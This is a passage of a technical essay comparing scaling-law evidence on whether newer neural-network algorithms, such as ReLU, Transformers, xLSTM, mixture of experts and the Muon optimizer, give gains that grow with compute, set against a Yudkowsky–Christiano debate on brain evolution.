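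ReLU alone doesn't ensure that deep networks train reliably. Massucco, Murari and Schönlieb (2025), in *Deep Network Trainability via Persistent Subspace Orthogonality*, trained ReLU networks of 5 to 200 layers on MNIST. Neither the standard random initial weights for ReLU nor independent orthogonal weights in each layer worked reliably at every depth. A more structured set of orthogonal weights did, both in plain networks and in networks with residual connections.

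A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x). The slope of x + F(x) is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 gives the error signal a direct path backwards whatever activation function the block contains. Normalization also helps by keeping signals at a manageable size. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes two methods, Fixup and SkipInit, that replace normalization with careful scaling at the start of training. Transformers have both residual connections and normalization, so whether they train at all depends much less on the activation function.

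Being able to train more layers doesn't make them useful. The 30-layer ReLU network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had an error rate of 38.6%, compared with 33.8% for the 14-layer network. Xiao and colleagues found that test accuracy in their plain tanh networks stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. They concluded that residual connections and normalization probably improve what a network can learn, as well as making it easier to train.

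### Gains from later activation functions

The original Transformer used ReLU. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), early language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 switched to GELU, and many current models use SwiGLU. GELU multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, which gives a smooth curve similar to ReLU. SwiGLU computes two weighted sums of the same inputs. It applies Swish, another smooth function similar to ReLU, to one sum and multiplies the result by the other, an operation called gating.

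Replacing ReLU with a smoother function has helped little. In *IGLU* (2026), a small GPT-2 model trained on Wikipedia articles had a test loss of 2.755 with ReLU and 2.761 with GELU. In *Masked Gated Linear Unit* (2025), GELU did slightly better than ReLU in small gated models. Neither comparison covers a range of model sizes. *PowLU* (2026) does cover a range, but it compares SwiGLU with a newer function called PowLU. Their fitted scaling curves almost overlap from 26 million to 368 million active parameters. PowLU may have advantages for stable training, but it didn't noticeably change the coefficient or the exponent of the scaling curve.

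The best evidence of a gain that grows with scale comes from Nvidia's *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026), which compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in six mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Both versions of each model had the same number of parameters and required the same number of operations. The last column converts the difference in loss into a compute-equivalent gain, using the slope of the paper's reference curve, on which loss is proportional to compute^−0.054.

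| Total parameters | Reduction in training loss with SwiGLU | Approximate compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.42% | 1.08 |
| 2 billion | 0.63% | 1.12 |
| 4 billion | 0.50% | 1.10 |
| 7 billion | 0.69% | 1.14 |
| 14 billion | 0.92% | 1.19 |
| 30 billion | 0.99% | 1.20 |

The absolute difference in loss also grew, from 0.008 to 0.015. If the improvement had been scale-invariant, the difference would have shrunk as both losses fell. Compute rose about 175-fold from the smallest model to the largest, so the increase in the gain corresponds to an exponent about 2% larger. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg estimated its net advantage at 15 to 20% for the largest model.

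They did not fit separate exponents. The dip at 4 billion parameters shows that the measurements are noisy. On validation data, the advantage fell from 0.94% at 14 billion parameters to 0.82% at 30 billion, but the largest model saw most of its training text at least twice, which complicates that comparison.

Small differences in slope can also come from how researchers set up an experiment or fit its results. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) examines how the best learning rate changes with depth. The fitted exponent can be slightly steeper for GELU than for ReLU even if the two would agree in much deeper networks. Starting weights chosen for ReLU also multiply the squared error signal in a GELU network by about 0.91 at each layer. After 50 layers, only about 1% remains, which is enough to make GELU look worse than it is.

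*Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (Queiruga, 2026) does fit separate scaling exponents for ordinary ReLU networks and gated ones, in which a ReLU's output is multiplied by a second weighted sum, though on much simpler problems. An ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer approximates a curve with straight segments. With n segments, each about 1/n wide, the error from ignoring the curve's bend is proportional to 1/n². A gated network can fit a parabola in each segment, which accounts for the bend and leaves an error proportional to 1/n³. Doubling the number of neurons therefore cuts the error to a quarter in the ordinary network and to an eighth in the gated one.

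Queiruga tested this on a smooth curve, using networks of 1 to 50 neurons. The fitted exponents for the number of parameters were 2.18 for ReLU and 3.12 for the gated network, close to the predicted 2 and 3. The gated networks also had larger exponents on five harder problems, including real measurements of noise from aircraft wings (0.39, against 0.25 for ReLU). On California house prices, both had an exponent of 0.09.

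The exponent clearly changes here, but the result may not carry over to language models. The theory requires a smooth target and training that gets close to the best possible fit, and Queiruga warns that other effects may dominate in large models. The better exponent also comes from multiplying two sums together, which changes more than the shape of the activation function. Squared ReLU also produces parabolas, so by the same reasoning it should match SwiGLU's exponent, and the Nvidia comparison therefore doesn't test the prediction.

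### A barrier to depth rather than a steeper scaling law

Before ReLU and its alternatives, a network's performance could stop improving after a few layers because the early layers weren't learning. ReLU let researchers add more layers before this happened. This earlier plateau resembles the later one described at the beginning, except that the older networks were limited by training rather than by what they could represent. Once the early layers could learn, the benefit of each additional layer depended on the rest of the design. None of the experiments with tanh and ReLU included scaling-law fits that could reveal a difference in exponents.

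A barrier may matter as much to Yudkowsky's argument as a steeper curve, because removing it could suddenly make a larger brain worthwhile. But engineers found several unrelated ways around the barrier within about a decade, which makes it less plausible that evolution would have needed one rare invention.

The comparison with ReLU can't be taken literally, either. Glorot and colleagues chose the function partly because it resembles real neurons, which don't fire until their input passes a threshold. Neurons in many kinds of animal behave this way, so dinosaur neurons probably did too. Vanishing error signals are a problem for networks that learn by backpropagation through many layers, and neuroscientists have not established that brains learn this way.

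## Evidence from controlled experiments: Transformers against LSTMs

Yudkowsky's other example of a better neural algorithm was the Transformer. It allows a more direct test than ReLU, because researchers have trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes on the same data and fitted a scaling law to each. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, its scaling law should have a larger exponent than the LSTM's.

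### Why a Transformer might use added compute better

An LSTM layer with u units carries about 2u numbers from each token to the next, however long the text is. It therefore has to discard information before it is clear what will matter later. A Transformer layer stores 2u numbers for every earlier token. Half form a key, which works like a label, and half form a value, which holds the content to pass on. To predict the next token, the layer compares the current position with all the keys and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. After 1,000 tokens, it can use 1,000 times as many stored numbers as the LSTM layer.

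A Transformer also learns connections between distant words more easily than an LSTM does. Suppose a name in the 10th position helps to predict a word in the 900th. In an LSTM, the error signal has to travel back through 890 steps, and it can fade much as it did in deep sigmoid networks. The LSTM's design slows this fading but doesn't prevent it. In a Transformer, attention connects the two positions directly.

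Both advantages could matter more in larger networks. A small language model can lower its loss a lot by learning which words commonly follow the last few. As the model grows, more of its remaining errors may involve connections between distant sentences, which a small memory handles badly. This would make the Transformer's advantage grow with scale, but the explanation is only plausible, not established.

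Attention also takes extra operations. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) count about 8u² multiplications per step in an LSTM layer and about 12u² + 2nu in a Transformer layer, where u is the layer's width and n is the number of positions it attends to. The 2nu term is larger than the 12u² term when n exceeds 6u, or 6,000 positions for a layer 1,000 units wide. On shorter texts, the two architectures need a similar number of operations per parameter.

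The Transformer also makes better use of graphics processors, an advantage separate from how much it learns from each operation. During training the whole text is available from the start, so a Transformer can process every position at once, whereas an LSTM must finish the 499th token before it can begin the 500th. Graphics processors are fast because they perform thousands of multiplications at the same time, so an LSTM often leaves much of their capacity idle.

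The compute-equivalent gain counts operations, so it leaves out this advantage. If, hypothetically, an LSTM ran at 10% of a chip's top speed and a Transformer ran at 40%, the Transformer would perform four times as many operations for the same money, in addition to any gain per operation. A company choosing an architecture cares about both, but only the gain per operation is relevant to Yudkowsky's comparison with brains, because neurons work in parallel however they are wired.

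### Early comparisons on text and speech

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web text, with the same 1,024-token context. On tokens near the start of the context, LSTMs did as well as Transformers with the same number of parameters, but they did worse on later tokens, as one would expect if their memory limited them.

In 2021, Christiano was referring to this comparison when he put the difference between the architectures at about threefold. He had in mind an LSTM that kept receiving small fixes, such as better normalization, and he expected careful initialization to help it keep up for longer. If he meant that an LSTM needs three times as many parameters, and training data grow in proportion, the difference in compute would be about ninefold. Someone replied online that LSTMs seemed to gain little beyond about 100 million parameters, so no single ratio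 could describe the difference. Christiano answered that researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs when the Transformer appeared. The step from the best existing design was therefore smaller than a comparison with a plain LSTM suggests.

Droppo and Elibol fitted separate scaling laws to LSTMs and Transformers trained on 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands to predict the next tenth of a second of sound. Both architectures had the same irreducible loss, 0.306, which supports treating it as a property of the data. The exponent for compute was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers, so doubling the compute cut the reducible loss by about 11% and 13% respectively. By the formula for the compute-equivalent gain, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the Transformer's relative advantage about 2.9 times larger.

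The LSTMs were better at small sizes, so a researcher with a small budget would have had reason to prefer them. But the speech task was nearly too easy to measure the difference well, because the best networks had a loss of about 0.32, only 0.014 above the estimated floor. Another fit in the same paper puts the floor at 0.316, which would reduce that gap to 0.004. This uncertainty could change both exponents considerably.

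### Testing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues made the most detailed comparison on text while trying to explain the 22,000-fold estimate of algorithmic progress. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built from components that were standard by 2023. Then they replaced one component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

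| Change from older to newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each block rather than after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal coding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalization, instead of LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

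Multiplying the individual gains overstated their combined effect. For all the changes from an LSTM to the newest Transformer, the product was 21.7, but comparing the two models directly gave 7.9. For the changes made since the first Transformers, the product was 3.55, but the direct comparison gave 1.33. Both products are about 2.7 times the measured value, so nearly all of the excess comes from the newer components.

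Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the components suit one another. An old component put into a modern model may perform worse than it did in the model it was designed for, which would make its replacement look more valuable than it was. The size of this effect depends on the method. The 1.33 comes from fitted scaling curves. Individual training runs gave 2.7, which is much closer to the product, although they also lowered the 7.9 to 5.9.

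To allow generously for what they did not test, they took estimates from other papers of 2-fold gains from mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold from better data and 1.6-fold from better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplied together with 7.9, these give a total of about 76. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times larger, so they tested whether some of the gains grow with scale.

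### A gap that widens with compute

For this test, the researchers trained three families of models on C4, a large collection of web pages. The "modern" Transformer had the newer components, while the "retro" Transformer used an early normalization, activation function, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule. The LSTM followed a recipe that Melis, Dyer and Blunsom published in 2017. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. The researchers subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each compute budget, starting at 10^16 operations.

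| Family | Coefficient | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM, one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gap of about 77-fold by extending the curves to the amount of compute used by notable models in 2017. They cite another estimate of 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 operations.

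The growth of the gap follows from the exponents. The earlier formula for the compute-equivalent gain started from the old algorithm's budget, but here it is more useful to start from the Transformer's budget, C′, and calculate how many times more compute an LSTM would need. With unprimed symbols for the LSTM and primed ones for the Transformer, equal loss means

a·(f·C′)^(−α) = a′·C′^(−α′)

and solving for f gives

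f = (a/a′)^(1/α)·C′^(α′/α − 1)

With the retro Transformer's exponent, the power on C′ is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's budget therefore roughly doubles the gap.

The two Transformers, by contrast, had almost the same slope, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference between them as scale-invariant. By the same formula, though, the small difference in slope still gives a power of 0.093/0.089 − 1, or 0.045, which would raise the modern Transformer's advantage by a factor of about 1.9 between 10^16 and 10^22 operations. Gundlach and colleagues also found little difference in slope between Transformers trained with AdamW and with SGD, although the SGD runs were less stable.

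### Dividing compute between parameters and data

Developers also got better at dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that the number of parameters grow as the 0.73 power of compute and the number of tokens as the 0.27 power. With ten times the compute, a developer would then use about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. In 2022 the DeepMind team behind the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Later researchers traced the earlier recommendation to experiments that used small networks, left some parameters out of the count, and had a warm-up period that was too long for short training runs.

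To estimate what this mistake cost, Gundlach and colleagues took the DeepMind team's fitted loss as correct:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. They calculated the loss for a network sized by the old recipe, then the smallest compute budget that would reach the same loss under the new one. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023, the old recipe gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the new recipe gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The new recipe could match the old recipe's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

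At 10^19 operations, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, the two recipes perform almost equally. By the same formula, the compute saving from the corrected recipe is 1.8-fold at 10^21 operations and about 46-fold at 10^25, with the architecture unchanged. Small experiments therefore didn't reveal how much compute the old recipe would waste in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues caution that nobody knows how many developers followed the old recipe, so the calculation doesn't show how much compute the correction saved in practice.

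### The extrapolated total

The three parts of the estimate for 2023 are as follows.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with the old division of compute | 352 | 72% |
| New division between parameters and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Newer components and mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Measured in logarithms, which turn multiplied gains into sums, the two changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88% of the total. The remaining difference from the 22,000-fold estimate is a factor of about 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues suggest possible explanations such as better data, better tokenizers, many small unmeasured improvements, or errors in their own exponents.

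At 10^16 operations, the same method gives a total improvement of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement they attribute to hardware over ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors per chip. A university group with a small budget would therefore have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms, while the largest developers gained far more from algorithms.

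The total also depends on whether one starts from the Transformer's budget or the LSTM's. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need roughly 1,400 times as much compute to match a retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations, in line with the 352 × 3.7 in the table. But a retro Transformer could match an LSTM trained on that budget with about 1/230 of the compute. Both figures describe the advantage "at 2023 compute", but they differ because the first compares the architectures at a much lower loss, which no LSTM has come near.

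### Progress relative to what?

If gains depend on scale, the measured speed of algorithmic progress depends on the algorithm used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all of the same design, trained with 4.1 times more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when LSTMs are the baseline. Compared with dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, they remain twice as efficient from year to year, so the rate of improvement is zero.

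Almost all of the 63% comes from the widening gap between the two older architectures. The gap grows as roughly the 0.33 power of compute, so multiplying compute by 4.1 multiplies the gap by 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6. Compared with Transformers sized by the Kaplan recipe, the same models would appear to improve even faster at large budgets, because that recipe gets worse as compute grows. The formula above gives an improvement of about 80% a year between 10^24 and 10^25 operations.

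These rates are all correct, but 63% a year can look like continuing invention when there is none, as with the single invention described earlier. The growth would stop as soon as budgets stopped growing. Forecasts that treat algorithms and compute as separate sources of progress would include improvements that limits on chips or electricity could prevent.

Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement about when brains improved has a similar structure. Suppose that the ancestors of apes evolved an algorithm with a larger exponent, and that later hominids only added neurons. The hominid algorithm's advantage over a dinosaur's would then seem to grow with every increase in brain size, even though the algorithm was the same as a chimpanzee's. Evidence that hominids gained more from their neurons than dinosaurs would have therefore can't show whether any new algorithm appeared after the split from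 chimpanzees.

### How reliable is the LSTM's slope?

Most of the 3,360-fold total depends on the difference between the two exponents, 0.067 and 0.093. Statistical error in the fits is small, at most 0.001 for each exponent. Gundlach and colleagues consider tuning and the choice of data more serious sources of error, so they recalculated the total with the difference 25% larger and 25% smaller. When they kept the curve fixed at its measured value at 10^16 operations and changed only its slope, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is less informative because changing the slope that way also contradicts the measured losses. Varying the irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the total much less.

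In all these tests, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gains. The qualitative conclusion is therefore more robust than the estimated total, but only if the LSTM's exponent is roughly right. The experiments cover a narrow range of compute. At about six operations per parameter per token and 40 tokens per parameter, training the largest LSTM took about 10^17 operations. By the published fit, an LSTM needs more than 5 × 10^17 operations to reach a loss of 4.4, so even the 29-fold gap probably involves some extrapolation. The estimate for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude.

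The LSTM had only one layer at every size, while the Transformers grew from 2 layers to 16. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two-layer LSTMs, which did worse at every scale and had a flatter slope. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs work best with about one layer for every 256 units of width, so a single layer is reasonable for networks this narrow, though it would be an odd choice for an LSTM with billions of parameters.

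Most of the parameters in a small LSTM of this kind are also in the table that every model needs to convert its vocabulary, here 50,257 tokens, into numbers and back. In an LSTM 384 units wide, the table takes up 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest Transformer has a table of 12.9 million parameters and more than half of its parameters in its layers. Most of the extra compute in the LSTM experiments therefore went into a larger table rather than into better processing of sequences. A much larger LSTM would divide its parameters differently, and its slope might differ too.

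Tuning could matter as much as architecture. Melis and colleagues' training recipe included dropout to prevent memorization. In a test at a width of 64 units, removing dropout cut the LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, which is as large as the entire gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer at a loss of 5.3. Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout from their baseline and tuned the learning rate carefully, but they took most other settings from published recipes, and those settings may have effects they didn't find.

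One of those settings limited how far back the LSTM could learn. Its error signal travelled back through at most 32 tokens, a common shortcut for LSTMs, while the Transformer learned from whole sequences of 128 tokens. Letting the signal travel further might have helped the LSTM, but longer sequences might have helped the Transformer more, because Kaplan and colleagues found its advantage in the later part of a 1,024-token context.

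Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and never made a comparable effort for LSTMs. Their Transformer exponent agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in a 2024 study with the same tokenizer. But the DeepMind team, which used a different tokenizer and different data, found a Transformer exponent of 0.154. That difference is larger than the one between the Transformer and the LSTM in this experiment. Comparing the exponents of two architectures is therefore only useful when everything else stays the same, not when the exponents come from different papers.

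### Redesigned recurrent networks

A better recurrent network might match the Transformer's slope. The most extensive test used xLSTM, a redesign by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM. In an ordinary LSTM, the gates that control what enters and leaves the memory depend on the layer's previous output, so training has to go token by token. The xLSTM layers tested remove that dependence, so training can process many tokens at once. Their memory still has a fixed size, but it is a matrix rather than a single list of numbers and can hold much more.

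Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, trained 292 Transformers with the design of Meta's Llama 2 and 380 xLSTMs. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the training runs used between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 operations. The largest run used several hundred thousand times as much compute as any run by Gundlach and colleagues. At every compute budget, xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer.

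The slopes were nearly identical. Beck and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each ratio of training tokens to parameters.

| Tokens per parameter | 22 | 44 | 110 | 220 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer exponent | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.049 |
| xLSTM exponent | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

These fits do not subtract an irreducible loss, so their exponents are smaller than those of Gundlach and colleagues and can't be compared with them. Within the table, the Transformer's exponent is slightly larger at every ratio of tokens to parameters. If the difference at 22 tokens per parameter is real, xLSTM's compute-equivalent gain would shrink by about a third as compute increases a thousandfold, but a difference this small could come from noise or tuning.

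xLSTM's advantage seems to come from cheaper processing rather than from learning more with each parameter. When Beck and colleagues compared the best model of each kind at each budget, models with the same number of parameters had about the same loss. But an xLSTM needs fewer operations per token because it doesn't compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the same budget pays for a larger network.

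If this explanation is right, the advantage should grow with the length of the text. Beck and colleagues repeated the comparison with contexts of 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens and found that it did. As the context grew, attention used more of the Transformer's compute, so the best Transformer for a given compute budget became markedly smaller, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

It also suggests why the advantage might shrink in larger models when the context stays the same. In an 8,192-token context, a Transformer attends to about 4,100 earlier positions on average. By Droppo and Elibol's count, attention adds about 90% to the other multiplications in a layer 768 units wide, but only about 17% in a layer 4,096 units wide. Avoiding attention therefore saves a smaller share of the computation in the wider network. This would fit the Transformer's slightly steeper slope, though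 Beck and colleagues don't test the explanation.

Christiano's expectation that recurrent networks could keep up has proved fairly accurate, although the changes went far beyond better normalization. xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with Transformer-style feedforward layers, so it differs from a Transformer mainly in how it combines information from different positions. Its result weakens the case that Transformers scale well because of their direct access to every earlier token. The old LSTM's flatter slope may have come from its small memory, lack of depth or poor tuning, all of which developers could change without adopting attention.

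But loss averaged over all tokens may hide some of the disadvantages of a fixed-size memory. Nearby text is enough to predict most words, so a network could match a Transformer's average loss and still fail to recall an exact number from many pages earlier. Beck and colleagues measured only loss and running speed, leaving tests on long documents and practical tasks to future work.

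## Evidence from controlled experiments: changes made since the Transformer

Since the Transformer became standard, researchers have changed how many of its parameters process each token, how training adjusts them, and how often each layer runs. The advantage of using only some parameters for each token seems to grow with compute, while most gains from better training methods hold steady or shrink. Many of these gains are less than twofold, and a badly tuned baseline can easily create or hide a gain of that size.

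### Mixture of experts

Feedforward layers, which process each position in the text separately, hold most of a Transformer's parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces them with many networks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. If a layer has 64 experts the size of the original and only one runs for each token, it has 64 times as many parameters but needs almost the same number of operations.

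Clark and colleagues (2022) modelled how mixture-of-experts networks scale when trained on a fixed 130 billion tokens, and concluded that ordinary dense models would overtake them beyond a certain size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argue that the fixed amount of text caused this result. Mixtures of experts need longer training to compete, so giving a larger network no more text than a small one hurts their performance more than that of dense models.

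Krajewski and colleagues trained over 100 mixture-of-experts models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters on 16 to 130 billion tokens, along with dense models for comparison. They fitted a curve to each kind:

Dense: L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127

Mixture of experts: L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

N is the number of parameters, including idle ones, and D is the number of tokens. G is the granularity, the number of smaller experts that replace each full-sized one. The mixture of experts has the larger exponent for data, so it gains more from extra text, but it does worse when text is scarce because its coefficient is also larger. The dense model gains more from each added parameter because it uses all its parameters for every token.

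With the best choice of N, D and G at each budget, a mixture of experts trained with 10^20 operations should match a dense model trained with 20 times as many. At 10^25 operations, the dense model would need more than 40 times as many. Little of this growth comes from the difference in scaling exponents. When parameters and data grow in the best proportion, their exponents p and q combine into a compute exponent of pq/(p + q), which is 0.0632 for the dense model and 0.0645 for the mixture of experts. This 2% difference would raise the ratio by only about a quarter between 10^20 and 10^25 operations. Some of the remaining growth comes from dividing experts more finely as budgets increase. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), also describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes constants rather than exponents.

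The 40-fold figure is a long extrapolation, since none of the mixture-of-experts runs used much more than about 10^20 operations. It is also uncertain because the fitted irreducible loss of 0.47 is far below other estimates for web text. Irreducible loss varies with the data and tokenizer, but if 0.47 is too low, it would distort the curves most at large budgets.

In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group measured the gain more directly. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first found good learning rates and batch sizes separately for dense and mixture-of-experts models, because the two need different settings. Then they varied the share of experts in use from 100% down to 0.8% and fitted a formula to the compute-equivalent gain itself.

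In every design tested, the gain grew as a power of compute. For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time, with experts of nearly the best size, the fitted formula gives the following gains over a dense model.

| Compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.9 |
| 10^20 | 4.5 |
| 10^22 | 7.2 |

Each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 26%. To check the prediction at the largest budget, Tian and colleagues trained a mixture of experts with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on a trillion tokens. The mixture of experts reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This comparison confirms the size of the gain at one large scale, but the evidence that the gain grows with compute comes from the smaller runs.

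The two groups agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. At 10^20 operations and roughly the sparsity that Krajewski and colleagues used, the formula from Tian and colleagues gives a gain between 5 and 6 rather than 20. Tian and colleagues tuned the two kinds of model separately and tested their prediction with a large run, so their lower figure is probably more reliable.

Both groups found that mixtures of experts benefit from more data. Tian and colleagues' fits imply that, with 10^20 operations, it is best to train a mixture of experts on about 34 billion tokens but a dense model on only 22 billion. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence on data in very small networks. Across more than 2,000 training runs, mixtures of experts consistently failed to beat dense models at 10 or 20 million active parameters, but usually beat them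 at 50 million or more. When the researchers trained the 10-million models on 20 times as much text and the 20-million models on 5 times as much, the results resembled those at 50 million. So the advantage depended on the total amount of training, not just on network size.

In the same experiments, dividing a dense layer into smaller pieces that all remained active made it worse. The gain came from adding experts that were idle for most tokens, which kept helping even when the feedforward layers had 128 times as many parameters as they used at once. An added neuron in such a network needs memory but almost no extra computation. A brain would not save as much, because neurons use energy even when they are inactive.

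### Comparing equal numbers of parameters

A fairer comparison for brains would limit the total number of neurons, not just the number active at once. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, came close to this by giving dense and mixture-of-experts models the same total parameters and the same compute. They trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. They also searched for a good shape for the dense model and used the same published rules to set learning rates and batch sizes for both kinds.

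The best models used about 20% of their parameters for each token, at both sizes. A 2-billion-parameter mixture of experts had 0.0064 bits per character less prediction error than a dense model trained with equal compute. Giving the dense model 1.8 times as much compute lowered its error by 0.0113 bits per character. Interpolating between these results gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4, far below the sevenfold gain that Tian and colleagues found when they let the total parameter count grow.

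Because each token needs fewer operations, the mixture of experts processed 4.6 times as many tokens for the same compute. When the researchers instead trained it on repeated passes over the dense model's smaller dataset, its advantage shrank slightly, but its error was still lower. Repeating the data did more harm on some tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 32.9% to 24.6%, about what random guessing would achieve.

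Li, Xuyang and colleagues did not fit an exponent, so their results don't show whether the 1.4-fold gain grows. The results do show that most of the larger gains in other studies depend on many more parameters. In the toy model of brain size, that would correspond to making most added neurons use almost no resources, rather than using the same neurons better.

### Muon and other optimizers

An optimizer is the rule that turns error signals into changes to a network's parameters. The standard one, AdamW, sets the step size for each parameter from the recent history of that parameter's error signal. Muon treats each layer's table of weights as a whole. It starts from the matrix of desired changes, G = U·Σ·Vᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the strength of the change along each. Muon approximately removes Σ and changes the weights along U·Vᵀ, so that a few strong directions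 don't dominate the step. The related optimizers SOAP and Shampoo also work with whole matrices.

In 2025 several groups reported that Muon saved compute but disagreed about how much. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites an early report that found a consistent twofold speedup over AdamW in models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reported a smaller benefit, with Muon needing 10 to 15% fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

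Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of the large speedups reported for new optimizers came from weak baselines. For a model with about 100 million parameters, they found that changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe could make training twice as fast, which is as large a speedup as was claimed for many new optimizers.

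They then compared eleven optimizers, including AdamW, on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For models up to about half a billion parameters, they tuned every optimizer by adjusting one setting at a time until no further change helped. The best optimizers, all of them matrix-based, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at the smallest size but only 1.1 times as fast at the largest.

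This is the clearest reported case of a gain that shrinks with scale. If data grow in proportion to parameters, compute rises about 85-fold between those two sizes. If the gain kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at roughly 3 billion parameters. Yet developers have since used Muon to train models with more than a trillion parameters, which suggests they expect it to help at that size, though those training runs aren't controlled tests.

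Qiu and colleagues' explanation was that Wen and colleagues had extrapolated the settings for their largest models from smaller ones, and a small mistake in doing so could erase Muon's advantage. If loss falls as the 0.05 power of compute, a 2% error in loss is equivalent to about a 40% difference in compute, as large as the entire gain from Muon.

To avoid such mistakes, Qiu and colleagues worked out how each optimizer's learning rate should change with a network's width and depth, so that each step changes every layer's output by a similar amount. They also made weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, inversely proportional to the width. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo each trained models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew if the rules were incorrect.

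The disagreement isn't fully settled, because the two experiments differ in more than tuning. Wen and colleagues found their smallest speedup when training on eight times the usual amount of text per parameter. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), which tested models with up to 720 million parameters, found that plain Muon got worse as models grew, while a variant called D-Muon remained consistent. This makes it more likely that the details of how researchers scale Muon, rather than its basic idea, determine whether the gain lasts.

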